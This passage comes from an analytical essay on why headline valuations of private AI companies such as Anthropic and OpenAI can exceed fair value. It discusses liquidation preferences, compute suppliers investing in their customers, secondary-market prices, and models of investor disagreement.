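Gornall and Strebulaev (2021), in *A Valuation Model of Venture Capital-Backed Companies with Multiple Financing Rounds*, allowed for such later rounds and applied the model to 19,000 companies. They found that future rounds made little difference to the value of most securities but greatly reduced the value of seniority and high multiples. The newest preferred shares were worth 56% more than common shares on average, the same gap as in the 2020 article. In a version of the abstract in *Call For Papers for Fall 2023, deadline 8/25*, headline valuations exceed fair values by 39%, and ignoring future rounds overstates the effect of liquidation preferences by more than 100%.

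The 39% and the 48% come from very different samples, so the difference doesn't measure the error in the earlier article. But the later work suggests that the earlier estimates are too high for companies with the strongest protections, such as SpaceX in 2008.

Other evidence points to larger corrections. American companies have to value their common stock for tax purposes when they grant options to staff. The working paper cites figures from eShares, a provider of these valuations, which imply that the newest preferred price is 186% above the value of common stock at the median company that has reached its third main funding round. These valuations are probably biased downward, though, because a low figure lets companies grant options more cheaply.

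The basic finding has held up better than any particular estimate of the excess. Ouyang, Yu and Jagannathan (2020) treat it as a known upward bias in later-stage valuations in *Return to Venture Capital in the Aggregate*, their study of returns on 17,242 ventures. For a start-up with unknown terms, an excess of 30% to 50% is a reasonable first guess. It is a poor guess for a company whose terms are known to be mild or that is about to list, and both conditions applied to Anthropic in May 2026.

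### Anthropic's preference

Forge lists the same 1x, non-participating preference for every class of Anthropic preferred stock from May 2023 to May 2026. All classes rank equally, so an investor who paid $589.01 a share is not paid before one who paid $11.23. The shares carry a 6% dividend, which doesn't accumulate if unpaid. These terms are close to the mildest in Gornall and Strebulaev's sample.

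Forge puts Anthropic's total funding at $118 billion, which is roughly what preferred holders could claim in total and only 12% of the $965 billion headline valuation. A takeover at any price above about $118 billion would repay all of them, so even a 1x preference of equal rank would protect the newest investors against a very large fall in value.

If a buyer had paid $400 billion for Anthropic in the summer of 2026, investors who had paid $589.01 a share in May or $259.14 in February would have taken their money back instead of converting to common shares. Earlier investors would have done better by converting, and they and the common holders would have received about $218 a share. If Anthropic had instead listed at $400 billion and all its preferred shares had converted, every share would have been worth $244. The preference would therefore have been worth $345 a share to a May investor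 in the takeover and nothing in the listing.

How much this lowers the estimate of what investors thought Anthropic was worth depends on how likely they thought a cheap takeover was. Suppose they expected the company to end up worth either $2 trillion or $400 billion and, as before, to break even on average:

| Chance that the $400B outcome is a takeover | Implied chance of reaching $2T | Expected value of Anthropic | Headline above expected value |
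|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35% | $965B | 0% |
| 10% | 33% | $927B | 4% |
| 25% | 29% | $865B | 12% |
| 50% | 21% | $743B | 30% |

The low chances are the realistic ones. The largest takeover mentioned in the working paper is the phone company Vodafone's $172 billion purchase of its rival Mannesmann in 1999, and in the paper's model every exit above $100 billion is a listing. Very few companies could pay $400 billion for Anthropic, and competition authorities would probably object to most of those buyers.

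After a complete collapse, by contrast, many companies could afford to buy Anthropic. In a $60 billion takeover, preferred holders would recover about half of their money and common holders would get nothing. A May investor would receive about $299 a share, compared with $37 if all shares were alike. But the takeover would have to happen before Anthropic listed, which it did in November. The round closed on 28 May, and Negi (2026), in *Anthropic IPO & Cap Table*, reports that on 1 June Anthropic announced it had submitted a draft prospectus. Even if investors saw a 5% chance of a $60 billion sale before the listing, the preference would have been worth only about $13 a share to them, or 2% of the price.

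The preference paid nothing, because the listing valued Anthropic above the May round and a converted share was worth more than the return of the original investment. The Anthropic prospectus is consistent with a full conversion, since its cover describes only common stock. New investors bought Class A shares, while Class N shares, which carry no votes, belong mainly to "strategic business partners". The two classes have identical rights apart from voting and conversion. Amazon's preferred stock also had no votes, so it probably became Class N.

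Conversion terms would have mattered if the listing had gone badly. In many start-ups, holders of a majority of preferred shares can force the rest to convert into common shares. Early investors often want this because they would make a large profit even at a low listing price. Investors who paid $589.01 a share hold about 13% of the preferred shares that Forge lists. If Anthropic's contracts had such a clause and each share carried one vote, these investors could not have stopped a listing at half the price they had paid.

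### OpenAI and smaller companies

OpenAI needs a separate estimate. SoftBank holds preferred shares in the company, which had not listed by early December 2026, so any preference from OpenAI's March round has already lasted longer than the one Anthropic's investors got in May.

A single clause can greatly change how far a headline valuation exceeds fair value, even at a very large company. In the working paper, Uber's $68 billion headline valuation was only 12% above fair value. It would have been 52% above if Uber's newest investors had also been able to veto a public listing below the price they paid. Adding the same veto raised the average excess for the ten largest private companies in the sample from 23% to 70%. Applying Uber's two percentages to OpenAI's $852 billion headline valuation gives fair values of $761 billion and $561 billion. Even the 12% correction may be too large for OpenAI,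 since a takeover is less likely at its size, but the 52% correction can't be ruled out without knowing whether OpenAI's investors have such a veto.

A company that struggles to fill a round can lower its price or offer investors better terms, but only a lower price changes the headline valuation. OpenAI lowered its asking price in the autumn of 2026, which makes it less likely that the company used generous terms to keep its valuation high, though it could also have offered better terms.

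Terms can vary widely among smaller companies in the same field. The 2017 sample includes Uptake, whose software predicts when industrial machines will fail, and Zoox, a developer of self-driving cars. Uptake's investors had seniority, a preference above 1x and dividends that built up, and its headline valuation of $1.1 billion was 187% above fair value. Zoox's newest investors had none of these protections, and its $1.6 billion headline valuation was 39% above fair value. Zoox's headline valuation was about one and a half times Uptake's, but its fair value was almost three times as high.

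## Allowing for investors who also sell to the company

The calculations so far assume that investors profit only from their shares. A chip maker or cloud provider may also invest to sell more compute (computing capacity), and can then rationally pay more for the shares than it thinks they are worth.

### The break-even condition

Such a supplier breaks even when

stake value = cash invested − extra profit from the sales.

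Suppose a supplier pays $10 billion for 2% of an AI company, which gives a headline valuation of $500 billion. In return, the company commits to buying $30 billion of compute from the supplier, which earns a 40% margin. The supplier would have sold half of that compute to other customers anyway, so the deal adds $15 billion in sales and $6 billion in profit. The supplier therefore breaks even if its stake is worth $4 billion, which would value the company at $200 billion.

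Because the supplier bought only a fiftieth of the company, every $1 billion of extra profit lowers the break-even value by $50 billion. The result depends heavily on how much of the compute would have sold elsewhere:

| Compute the supplier would have sold anyway | Extra profit | Company value at which it breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | $0 | $500B |
| Three quarters | $3B | $350B |
| Half | $6B | $200B |
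| A quarter | $9B | $50B |

If the supplier could have sold all of the compute to other customers, the correction is zero. The bottom row is the least realistic, because a company worth $50 billion might not be able to pay for $30 billion of compute.

The break-even value is the lowest valuation at which the deal makes sense for the supplier, not an estimate of what the supplier thinks the company is worth. A supplier that thought the company was worth the full $500 billion would sign the same contract and expect to gain $6 billion.

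Overpaying for shares also works like a discount on compute. A supplier that pays $6 billion too much for its stake has in effect taken 20% off a $30 billion order. Both companies may prefer this to a direct discount, which would lower the supplier's reported cloud margin and leave the customer with a lower headline valuation.

The 40% margin in the example is close to that of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026) gives AWS operating income of $17.77 billion on sales of $45.98 billion, a margin of 39%. But that margin is an average over all customers, and it leaves out the return Amazon needs on the money invested in its data centres. The break-even value also depends on when the profit arrives. If the $6 billion of extra profit is spread evenly over ten years and the supplier discounts it at 10% a year,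 it is worth $3.7 billion today, and the break-even value rises from $200 billion to about $316 billion.

### How cloud providers saw their investments

Internal documents show that some cloud providers connected their investments with future sales. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered five companies to hand over documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), describes the documents' contents up to September 2024.

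The documents suggested to the FTC's staff that several companies saw a link between their investments and their cloud contracts, although at least one company had said publicly that the two were separate and that different teams had negotiated them. One provider listed the opportunity for a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for its partnership. The contracts required the AI companies to spend much of the money they received on the investor's cloud, a practice the staff call circular spending.

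In those early deals, the commitments were about as large as the investments. According to press reports that the FTC collected, Anthropic committed at least $4 billion to Amazon's cloud before Amazon invested its second $4 billion. It also committed at least $3 billion to Google's cloud, and Google invested $2.55 billion. When the commitment equals the investment, an investor with a 40% margin earns extra profit of at most 40% of the cash it invested, so the break-even value is at least 60% of the headline valuation. Amazon's early investments bought convertible notes, so they didn't set a headline valuation.

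The partnerships gave the cloud providers other valuable rights:

- **Revenue:** The providers received a share of some of their partners' sales. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's profits was reportedly capped at $92 billion.
- **Products:** At least one AI company could not release a new model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud.
- **Technology:** Several agreements gave providers access to model designs and training methods, in some cases with permission to use them commercially.
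- **Information:** One provider received weekly revenue trends and updates on its partner's customers. Another document described a partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" for planning data centres.

A provider that values such rights at $1 billion can pay $1 billion more for its shares, so the break-even condition should include the value of the rights as well as the extra profit. Discounts have the opposite effect because they reduce the profit on each sale. The FTC's staff found that some partners paid much less for compute than they would have under certain advertised discounts. The report does not disclose the details needed to value either effect for a particular deal.

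### The deals behind the 2026 valuations

By late 2026, the purchase commitments had grown far larger than the investments that accompanied them.

| Supplier and customer | Supplier's investment | Customer's commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75B by October 2024 | $250B, agreed in October 2025 |
| Amazon and OpenAI | $50B, paid by July 2026 | About $138B |
| Nvidia and OpenAI | $30B committed in February 2026 | At least 10 gigawatts of systems in the 2025 letter of intent |
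| Amazon and Anthropic | $18B paid, up to $15B more | At least $110.0B by April 2036 |
| Google and Anthropic | About $10B in 2026 on top of earlier stakes, up to $20B more | At least $121.3B by July 2033 |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | Up to $5B | At least $44.9B by mid-2033 |
| Nvidia and Anthropic | Up to $10B | Up to 1 gigawatt of systems |

Microsoft's $250 billion contract came with OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, which turned Microsoft's earlier rights into a stake of about 27%. Microsoft bought no new shares then, so even a very profitable contract could not have inflated a round price. The partnership has since loosened. As Peterson describes, an April 2026 amendment kept OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft until 2030, up to a total cap, and ended Microsoft's payments to OpenAI.

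Amazon's investment in OpenAI is the closest real case to the example. AIStockWire's compute contract tracker, *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), counts $248 billion of business for Amazon from the two companies. Subtracting Anthropic's $110 billion leaves $138 billion from OpenAI. OpenAI had agreed to $38 billion of that in November 2025, before Amazon invested, so at most about $100 billion could have depended on the investment. If Amazon earns a 40% margin and would have sold half of that $100 billion of compute anyway, its extra profit is $20 billion. Amazon would then break even on its $50 billion investment if OpenAI were worth $511 billion, 40% below the $852 billion headline valuation.

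Nvidia's original plan for investing in OpenAI tied the money to chips even more directly. In a non-binding letter of intent signed in September 2025, Nvidia proposed to invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems (the industry measures large data centres by the electricity they use). Nvidia later committed $30 billion in OpenAI's early 2026 round.

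Microsoft and Nvidia jointly announced investments in Anthropic in November 2025. According to AllMind, Anthropic committed at the same time to buy $30 billion of compute from Microsoft, and its February 2026 round included part of the two companies' money. Anthropic's minimum compute purchase from Microsoft has since risen to $44.9 billion.

Anthropic's prospectus gives the firmest figures for any of these contracts. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, adds up its minimum spending with Google, Amazon and Microsoft to $276.2 billion. Once the suppliers deliver the capacity, Anthropic has to pay for it even if it goes unused. The minimums make up 31% of Anthropic's total commitments of $895.4 billion, almost all of which are for compute and infrastructure. That total excludes a plan to buy Google-designed chips for 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic expects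 to cost $125 billion to $150 billion.

Further promised investment depends partly on the same contracts. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon's remaining $15 billion becomes available in steps of $5 billion, and that Google's remaining $20 billion depends on conditions in compute agreements and on Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic had drawn none of Google's $20 billion by the end of June.

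A supplier can also lend its customer the money to buy its products. Broadcom, which helps make Google's chips, agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes as payment for leased equipment. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic can never draw the loan as cash, and the interest is added to the debt. This finances Broadcom's own sales much as an equity investment would, but it does not change the price of the May round.

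In October 2025 AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, gave its customer OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the warrants in stages as it installs up to 6 gigawatts of AMD chips and as AMD's share price reaches set targets, the last of which is $600. At that price, all the shares would be worth $96 billion.

The supplier in the worked example could likewise have given the AI company $6 billion of its own shares instead of overpaying for its stake by $6 billion. The cost to the supplier and the benefit to the AI company would have been similar, but the supplier would have paid only $4 billion for the 2% stake, and the press would have reported a valuation of $200 billion. Warrants like AMD's make OpenAI somewhat more valuable, because OpenAI owns them, but they don't inflate the price of OpenAI's stock.

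### Would the compute have sold anyway?

The break-even condition is hard to apply to commitments as large as Anthropic's. In 2026 Amazon paid $10 billion for Anthropic's preferred stock, and Anthropic promised Amazon at least $110 billion of business. At a 40% margin, that business would bring in $44 billion of profit. If the investment caused even 23% of those purchases, Amazon would recover its $10 billion even if the shares were worthless. If it caused none of them, no correction is needed. Outsiders cannot observe the percentage, so they have to estimate it from market conditions and Anthropic's other contracts.

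Compute was scarce in 2026. *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Amazon expected to fall short of demand even after spending that much. On a call in October, Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors that customers were taking AI capacity almost as soon as Amazon installed it, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026).

Suppliers have an interest in making demand sound strong, but Anthropic's bills support their claims. In the third quarter, Anthropic used $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the prospectus as saying that this compute cost "significantly more" than comparable compute on multi-year contracts. So a supplier with spare machines could have charged short-term customers more than it was charging Anthropic under a long contract.

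The FTC's staff found similar reasoning in one cloud provider's documents. The provider noted that it could resell the infrastructure or use it internally if its partner ran out of money. That made the partnership less risky, but it also means losing the partner's business would have cost the provider little.

Anthropic also signed large contracts with suppliers that apparently didn't invest in it. Zinner describes an agreement to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, which rents out data centres full of Nvidia chips, and mentions no investment in return. Either company can end the agreement from early 2027 with 90 days' notice. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* reports that Anthropic needed the capacity because it hadn't expected so much demand for its coding and office products. It would probably have bought a great deal from Amazon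 and Google even if neither had been a shareholder.

The correction for Anthropic's 2026 rounds therefore seems small, but the compute shortage may end before the contracts do. Amazon's contract runs until 2036, and a guaranteed minimum is most valuable to a supplier when other customers have stopped buying. Suppose the $30 billion of compute in the example is spread evenly over ten years, and the supplier could sell all of it elsewhere for the first five years and none of it after that. Sales in the last five years would then bring in $1.2 billion of extra profit a year. At a 10% discount rate, that profit is worth $2.8 billion today, which puts the break-even value at about $359 billion.

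The alternative customers may also depend on suppliers' money. OpenAI and Anthropic account for 89% of the contracts that AIStockWire tracks. If Amazon had sold Anthropic's compute to OpenAI instead, it would have been selling to another company it had invested in. This makes no difference to a single supplier deciding what to pay, because it could still make the sale to OpenAI. But if all the suppliers stopped investing at once, some of the demand that makes chips scarce would disappear.

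That dependence can change a lot within a year, as Anthropic's accounts show. In the first half of 2025, according to Zinner, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure, so at least half of that spending had to come from investors, lenders or savings. A year later, the same costs were 55% of revenue. Circular spending therefore describes Anthropic better in early 2025 than in 2026, when customer revenue covered its compute costs.

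Some of those customers buy through the suppliers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces, where providers offer its models alongside their own services. These customers are mostly other businesses, so the demand is real, but the marketplace sales give cloud providers another reason to want Anthropic to succeed, beyond their shares and their sales of compute.

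### Gains on shares a supplier already owns

A supplier that invested in earlier rounds also benefits when a new round sets a higher price, because it can report a gain on its old shares.

Amazon carries its Anthropic preferred stock at the last price it could observe, and updates that value when Anthropic sells similar shares at a new price. If the supplier in the example holds its 2% until a fund buys shares at a $1 trillion valuation, it can report a gain of about $10 billion (ignoring dilution) without selling any shares or receiving any cash.

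Amazon's quarterly filing, which AllMind quotes, attributes the company's $50.5 billion gain on its Anthropic preferred stock in the second quarter of 2026 to "observable changes in price related to Anthropic's fundings". The size of the gain fits that explanation. The price rose by $329.87 a share between the February and May rounds, which implies a holding of about 153 million shares.

A later valuation gives nearly the same number of shares. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that at the end of September Amazon valued its Anthropic preferred stock at $92.5 billion, or $56.40 for each common share it would convert into. That implies about 1.64 billion shares. Anthropic had by then split each share into ten, so Amazon's stake equals about 164 million pre-split shares, or 156 million without the ones it bought in the May round.

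These gains can be larger than the profits from a supplier's own business. Amazon earned $27.5 billion of operating income in the second quarter, about half as much as its gain on Anthropic. In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% but it had no new funding round, and Amazon adjusted the value of its Anthropic preferred stock by only $39 million, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The gains follow the dates of funding rounds much more closely than Anthropic's progress.

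In principle, this gives a supplier a reason to overpay. Suppose the supplier in the example already owned 10% of the company, which it had last valued at $250 billion. By paying $10 billion for 2% at a $500 billion valuation, it could report a $25 billion gain on its older shares. If its shareholders or managers cared mainly about reported profit, they might think the gain justified overpaying.

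The incentive is probably weaker than it looks from the numbers. Amazon disclosed the gain separately, so its shareholders could subtract it. Amazon's share price rose more than 9% after the second-quarter results, and Gerut credited the cloud business. A large gain also makes the next year's profit look worse by comparison. Xinhua notes that Amazon's net income fell in the third quarter of 2026 mainly because the same quarter of 2025 had included a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic.

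Amazon would also have reported almost the same gain if it had bought nothing in May, since other investors were paying $589.01 a share. So although Amazon benefited from the higher price, its gain doesn't show that Amazon caused it.

The reported value of a stake is also a poor guide to what its owner believes. Amazon re-estimates the fair value of its remaining convertible notes every quarter, which it doesn't do for its preferred stock. On 30 September, the estimate for the notes was about $79.44 per common share, 41% more than Amazon's figure for its preferred stock on the same day. Anthropic valued the same notes at $70.91 a share in its own accounts. Most of the gap between Amazon's two figures comes from accounting rules, so neither can be read as Amazon's opinion of Anthropic.

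### Did the supplier set the price?

Extra profit from compute sales can distort a headline valuation only if it affects the share price. If a supplier buys a few shares at a price that other investors negotiated, its own break-even value hardly matters. Suppose the company in the example raised the same $10 billion for 2%, but $8 billion came from investment funds with nothing to sell to it. Those funds would have to think the company was worth about $500 billion, whatever the supplier hoped to earn from its contract.

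AllMind lists financial investors as the leads of all four of Anthropic's main rounds from March 2025 to May 2026. The investment firms Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia led the last one, Series H. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that cloud providers invest in AI companies at a valuation the provider "declares" and then collect the money back as revenue. The claim about valuation is wrong for these rounds, because cloud providers did not lead them.

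The terms of Amazon's investment support the same conclusion. In its filing, Amazon describes its $5 billion Series H investment as the use of an option to take part in Anthropic's later rounds. An investor with such an option decides whether to buy at the price others have agreed. Cloud companies contributed about a quarter of the money that bought shares at $589.01 ($15 billion of $59.5 billion). That money may still have raised the price a little, because Anthropic would otherwise have had to find more buyers or sell fewer shares.

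Suppliers may even have paid too little a few weeks earlier. Google bought about $10 billion and Amazon about $5 billion of Series G-2 preferred stock under agreements signed in March and April 2026. If they paid the same $259.14 a share that investors had set for the rest of Series G in February, their combined shares were worth about $34 billion at May's price.

Part of that rise reflected news nobody had in March. But by early April, Anthropic's run-rate revenue had more than doubled since the February round, from $14 billion to over $30 billion, so outside investors would probably have paid more than February's price. When compute is scarce, a supplier has the stronger bargaining position and may get cheap shares as part of the deal. The price it pays then understates what the company is worth, and correcting for this raises the valuation.

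The critics' objection applies more strongly to OpenAI's round of early 2026, because Amazon and Nvidia provided about two thirds of the money. SoftBank paid the same price, which is some evidence that the price made sense for an investor without a cloud business. But SoftBank is not a purely financial investor either, since it controls the chip designer Arm and is OpenAI's partner in building data centres. The $511 billion break-even value calculated above for Amazon is too low if compute stays scarce, but a forecaster should take a correction of that kind seriously for this round.

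The clearest example of a strategic investor influencing the price is Mistral, a French AI company. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) records that ASML, which makes the machines used to manufacture advanced chips, led Mistral's September 2025 funding round, investing €1.3 billion for about 11% of the company. That implies a valuation of roughly €11.8 billion. ASML also received a long-term agreement to use AI in its products and research, and a seat on a committee that advises on Mistral's strategy. Mistral doesn't buy ASML's machines, so the extra profit would have to come from those benefits, and nobody has published an estimate of what they are worth to ASML.

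For other rounds, the announcement usually names the lead investor, and the dates show whether a supplier had committed its money beforehand and so accepted the price the lead set. The most useful evidence is a large purchase of the same shares, at the same price and on the same day, by an investor that has no commercial contract with the company.

Suppliers can also know more than those other investors. They may see a customer's weekly revenue figures and its plans for future compute, which are better evidence about an AI company than most funds can get before investing. A supplier's decision to buy is therefore somewhat informative even when its motives are mixed, and a refusal would be more informative. If Amazon had declined its option in May, despite the cloud contract and the gains on its older shares, outsiders would have had good reason to doubt the $965 billion valuation.

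## Asking whose opinion the price reflects

Even if a buyer has nothing to sell to the company and no special protection on its shares, the price it pays reflects only its own opinion. Investors who studied the same round and declined have no effect on the headline valuation. The gap between the price and investors' average opinion depends mainly on how much they disagree and how much of their money the company needs.

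### Disagreement without short selling

Suppose that investors with equal amounts of capital value an AI company at between $200 billion and $1,000 billion, with opinions spread evenly across that range. Their average valuation is $600 billion. The company needs only a tenth of their combined capital, so it can sell to the most optimistic tenth, all of whom value it at $920 billion or more. The round therefore clears at $920 billion, 53% above the average.

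More generally, if opinions run evenly from L to H and the round needs a fraction q of the capital, it clears at H − q(H − L). The average view is $600 billion throughout this table:

| Fraction of capital needed | Price if views run from $200B to $1,000B | Price if views run from $400B to $800B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $960B | $780B |
| 10% | $920B | $760B |
| 25% | $800B | $700B |
| 50% | $600B | $600B |
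| 75% | $400B | $500B |

In the 10% row, wider disagreement raises the price from $760 billion to $920 billion. A forecaster who saw that increase would probably conclude that investors had become more optimistic, even though their average view had not changed.

The economist Edward Miller made this argument about stock markets in 1977. As *Divergence of Opinion and Risk* (2009) summarises it, a share's price reflects only "the most optimistic minority", as long as that minority can buy the whole supply. Short sellers weaken the effect by adding to the supply. If they sold enough borrowed shares that optimists had to commit 25% of all capital instead of 10%, the price in the example would fall to $800 billion. Sceptics can rarely short a private company's shares.

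*Short-Sale Constraints, Differences of Opinion, and Overvaluation* tested Miller's idea on stocks that investors disagreed about and that were hard to short. Earlier tests had looked at only one condition at a time. Stocks that met both were significantly overvalued. Private AI companies also meet both, but we can't use a result from stocks that trade every day to determine how large the effect is in a funding round.

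The largest AI rounds may suffer less from this problem than small ones, because they need so much money. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites $285.9 billion as the total private AI investment in the United States in 2025. The $59.5 billion that investors paid for Anthropic shares at $589.01 each in May 2026 equals about a fifth of that, and OpenAI's $122 billion round equals 43%. The comparison is rough, since foreign investors and large listed companies also took part and more money was probably available in 2026. But a start-up can raise $50 million from a few enthusiasts much more easily than Anthropic can raise $59.5 billion from them.

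Investors can also correct for their own optimism. A fund that wins shares at $920 billion can work out that nine tenths of its peers valued the company at less, and may wonder what they noticed that it missed. If every investor moved its estimate halfway towards the average, estimates would range from $400 billion to $800 billion and the round would be priced at $760 billion. Overconfident investors correct less. *Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles*, which studies how bubbles depend on the number of shares available to trade, assumes that investors disagree because they overrate the accuracy of their own information.

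### Paying for the chance to resell

In Miller's argument, every buyer thinks the company is worth at least the price. In *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations*, Harrison and Kreps (1978) showed that the price can exceed even the most optimistic investor's valuation. They call investors speculative if the right to resell a share makes them willing to pay more for it than they would if they had to hold it forever.

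In their example, a share pays a dividend of either $1 or nothing each period, and investors value $1 next period at $0.75 today. Nobody can sell short, and there are two groups of investors, each rich enough to buy every share. After a period with no dividend, Group 1 sees a 1/2 chance of a dividend next period and Group 2 sees a 1/3 chance. After a period with a dividend, Group 1 sees a 1/3 chance of another and Group 2 sees a 3/4 chance.

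| | After no dividend | After a dividend |
|---|---|---|
| Value to Group 1 if held forever | $1.33 | $1.22 |
| Value to Group 2 if held forever | $1.45 | $1.91 |
| Lowest stable market price | $1.85 | $2.08 |

Group 2 values the share more highly in both situations, but the price has to be higher than even Group 2's valuations. If the share traded at those valuations, Group 1 could buy it for $1.45 after a period without a dividend, wait for the next dividend, and sell to Group 2 for $1.91. Harrison and Kreps calculate that this plan is worth $1.75 to Group 1, so the price after no dividend has to rise to at least $1.75. Group 2 can then plan to sell back to Group 1 at that higher price, which makes a share worth at least $2.03 to Group 2 after a dividend.

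Each increase justifies a smaller one, until the prices satisfy two equations. If p₀ is the price after no dividend and p₁ the price after a dividend, then

p₀ = 0.75 × [½p₀ + ½(1 + p₁)] and p₁ = 0.75 × [¼p₀ + ¾(1 + p₁)].

Solving them gives the last row of the table. After a period with no dividend, the price is 27% above what either group thinks the dividends are worth.

The model assumes that investors agree on what the price will be in every future situation, which Harrison and Kreps call a "heroic assumption". Private shares are also hard to resell, so the effect should be weak until a listing is near. Suppose a fund thinks an AI company is worth $700 billion to a permanent owner, but expects other investors to pay $1,000 billion when it lists in a year. If the fund requires a 15% return, it can pay up to $870 billion now. That price mostly reflects what the fund thinks other investors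 will believe about AI next year.

Anthropic's investors in May 2026 were in a similar position, since the company announced its draft prospectus four days after the round closed. Wang and Chen list highly valued private AI developers among the parts of the industry with bubble-like features, although they conclude that AI is a real technological revolution. They don't estimate how much the hope of reselling adds to any company's price.

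### When the company chooses its buyers

A company doesn't have to charge the highest price it can get. In the first example, investors with 37.5% of the capital value the company at $700 billion or more. If it sells at $700 billion, it gets orders for 3.75 times as many shares as it is offering and can choose its investors. It may do this because it prefers patient shareholders or wants the next round to be at a higher price. The headline valuation is then 24% lower than it could have been, though still above the average view of $600 billion.

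Anthropic's price probably included some discount of this kind in 2026. On 24 April, Tech Newsday's *Anthropic nears $1 trillion valuation as secondary market demand surges* (2026) reported that Anthropic was trading at close to $1 trillion on Forge, where existing shareholders sell shares. Its February round had valued it at $380 billion. Most of that increase could reflect its rapid revenue growth since February, but the May round's valuation of $965 billion was still slightly below April's secondary price.

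*To get into Anthropic right now, you need at least $25 million* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that the secondary price had reached $1.3 trillion to $1.4 trillion by September. One broker estimated that demand was three to five times supply, but that figure is an impression, and brokers may double-count investors who approach more than one of them. An investor quoted in the article said that Anthropic had tightened its process for letting new shareholders in.

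A company that favours certain investors in a round may accept a lower price from them. Limiting resales leaves outsiders competing for fewer shares, which raises the secondary price. The gap between the round price and the secondary price therefore exaggerates how cheap the round was.

A secondary price can also reflect the opinions of very few investors. The chief executive of Caplight, a private-market data platform, told Garfinkle that he had seen about $1.5 billion of interest in Anthropic since the start of April. That is about 0.1% of a $1.4 trillion company, far less than the 6% that set the price in May.

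### Secondary trades in OpenAI

Secondary markets give pessimistic shareholders a way to sell, and OpenAI's price fell there while its headline valuation rose. Augment's *Power 20 Q1* (2026), from another marketplace for private shares, reports that the price fell 22% in the first quarter of 2026, from $881.57 to $687.68 a share. The lower price valued OpenAI at about $765 billion, 10% below the $852 billion of the round it completed that quarter. Oninvest's *Investors lost interest in OpenAI shares on the secondary market*, citing Bloomberg, reports that holders could not find buyers for at least $600 million of OpenAI shares, while investors had $2 billion ready to spend on Anthropic's.

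Anthropic's secondary price rose 59% in that quarter. According to Augment, a new round at one leading AI company had previously raised the others' secondary prices too. This time OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices moved in opposite directions, so investors had probably changed their minds about the two companies more than about AI in general. A forecaster who looked only at OpenAI's price would have missed evidence that the change was specific to the companies.

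The secondary-market discount on OpenAI's shares was a poor guide to its next price. In November, investors bought shares at a pre-money valuation of $1.25 trillion, 47% above March's headline valuation. But OpenAI's trouble selling the rest of that round suggests that the discount had accurately reflected thin demand.

Small discounts deserve little weight because marketplaces disagree about valuations. In late April, Forge's chief executive put OpenAI's secondary valuation at about $880 billion, 15% above Augment's figure for the end of March. Tech Newsday calls this a discount to OpenAI's last round, although that round valued the company at $852 billion. The confusion may come from the share count, which marketplaces have to estimate to turn a price per share into a valuation.

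### Who gains from a high headline

Founders benefit from the publicity of a high valuation, and can get one by giving investors stronger protections, as SpaceX did in 2008. *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2019) asked investors how flexible they were on each term, and converted the answers to a scale from −100 (not at all flexible) to +100 (extremely flexible). Valuation averaged −20 and liquidation preferences −29, compared with −2 for participation rights and +28 for dividends. Investors therefore resist higher valuations, and a founder who wants one will probably have to offer something they value in return. The survey asked about each term separately, so it doesn't show how often founders make this trade.

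A high headline valuation can also help with recruitment. If the example company with 100 million shares offers a new employee 10,000 of them, the offer appears to be worth $100,000 at the headline price of $10. If common shares are worth only $8, the offer is worth $80,000, and not every candidate will know the difference. However, a high price also leaves new staff with less to gain. The effect on recruitment is hard to measure because people usually want to join companies that can raise money at high prices anyway.

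Like Amazon, investment funds can report gains when a new round raises the valuation of shares they already own. *U.S. mutual funds boost own performance with unicorn mark-ups* (McLaughlin and Somerville, 2016) found that some American funds had improved their results by raising the values of holdings such as Uber and Pinterest much faster than the stock market rose. In a few funds, private companies made up more than 5% of assets.

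Not all investors raise their valuations to match new rounds. Fortune (2015) reported that venture capital firms were doing so less often than before. Fidelity, a large mutual fund company, had already cut its valuation of Snapchat, and one major investor in the company valued its own stake even lower.

### How venture investors arrive at a price

Reading a price as a forecast assumes that investors made one. Gompers and colleagues surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms and interviewed another 29. They published a first version of the study in August 2016, so the answers predate the current AI boom.

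| | All firms | Early-stage | Late-stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make no cash-flow forecast | 20% | 31% | 7% |
| Forecast seven years or more ahead | 3% | 1% | 5% |
| Use no financial metric | 9% | 17% | 1% |
| Often make gut investment decisions | 44% | 48% | 37% |
| Set the valuation from the sum invested and the stake they want | 49% | 63% | 29% |

The rule in the last row can produce a valuation without an estimate of the company's worth. An investor that always puts in $10 million for a 20% stake invests at a post-money valuation of $50 million, whatever the start-up's product is.

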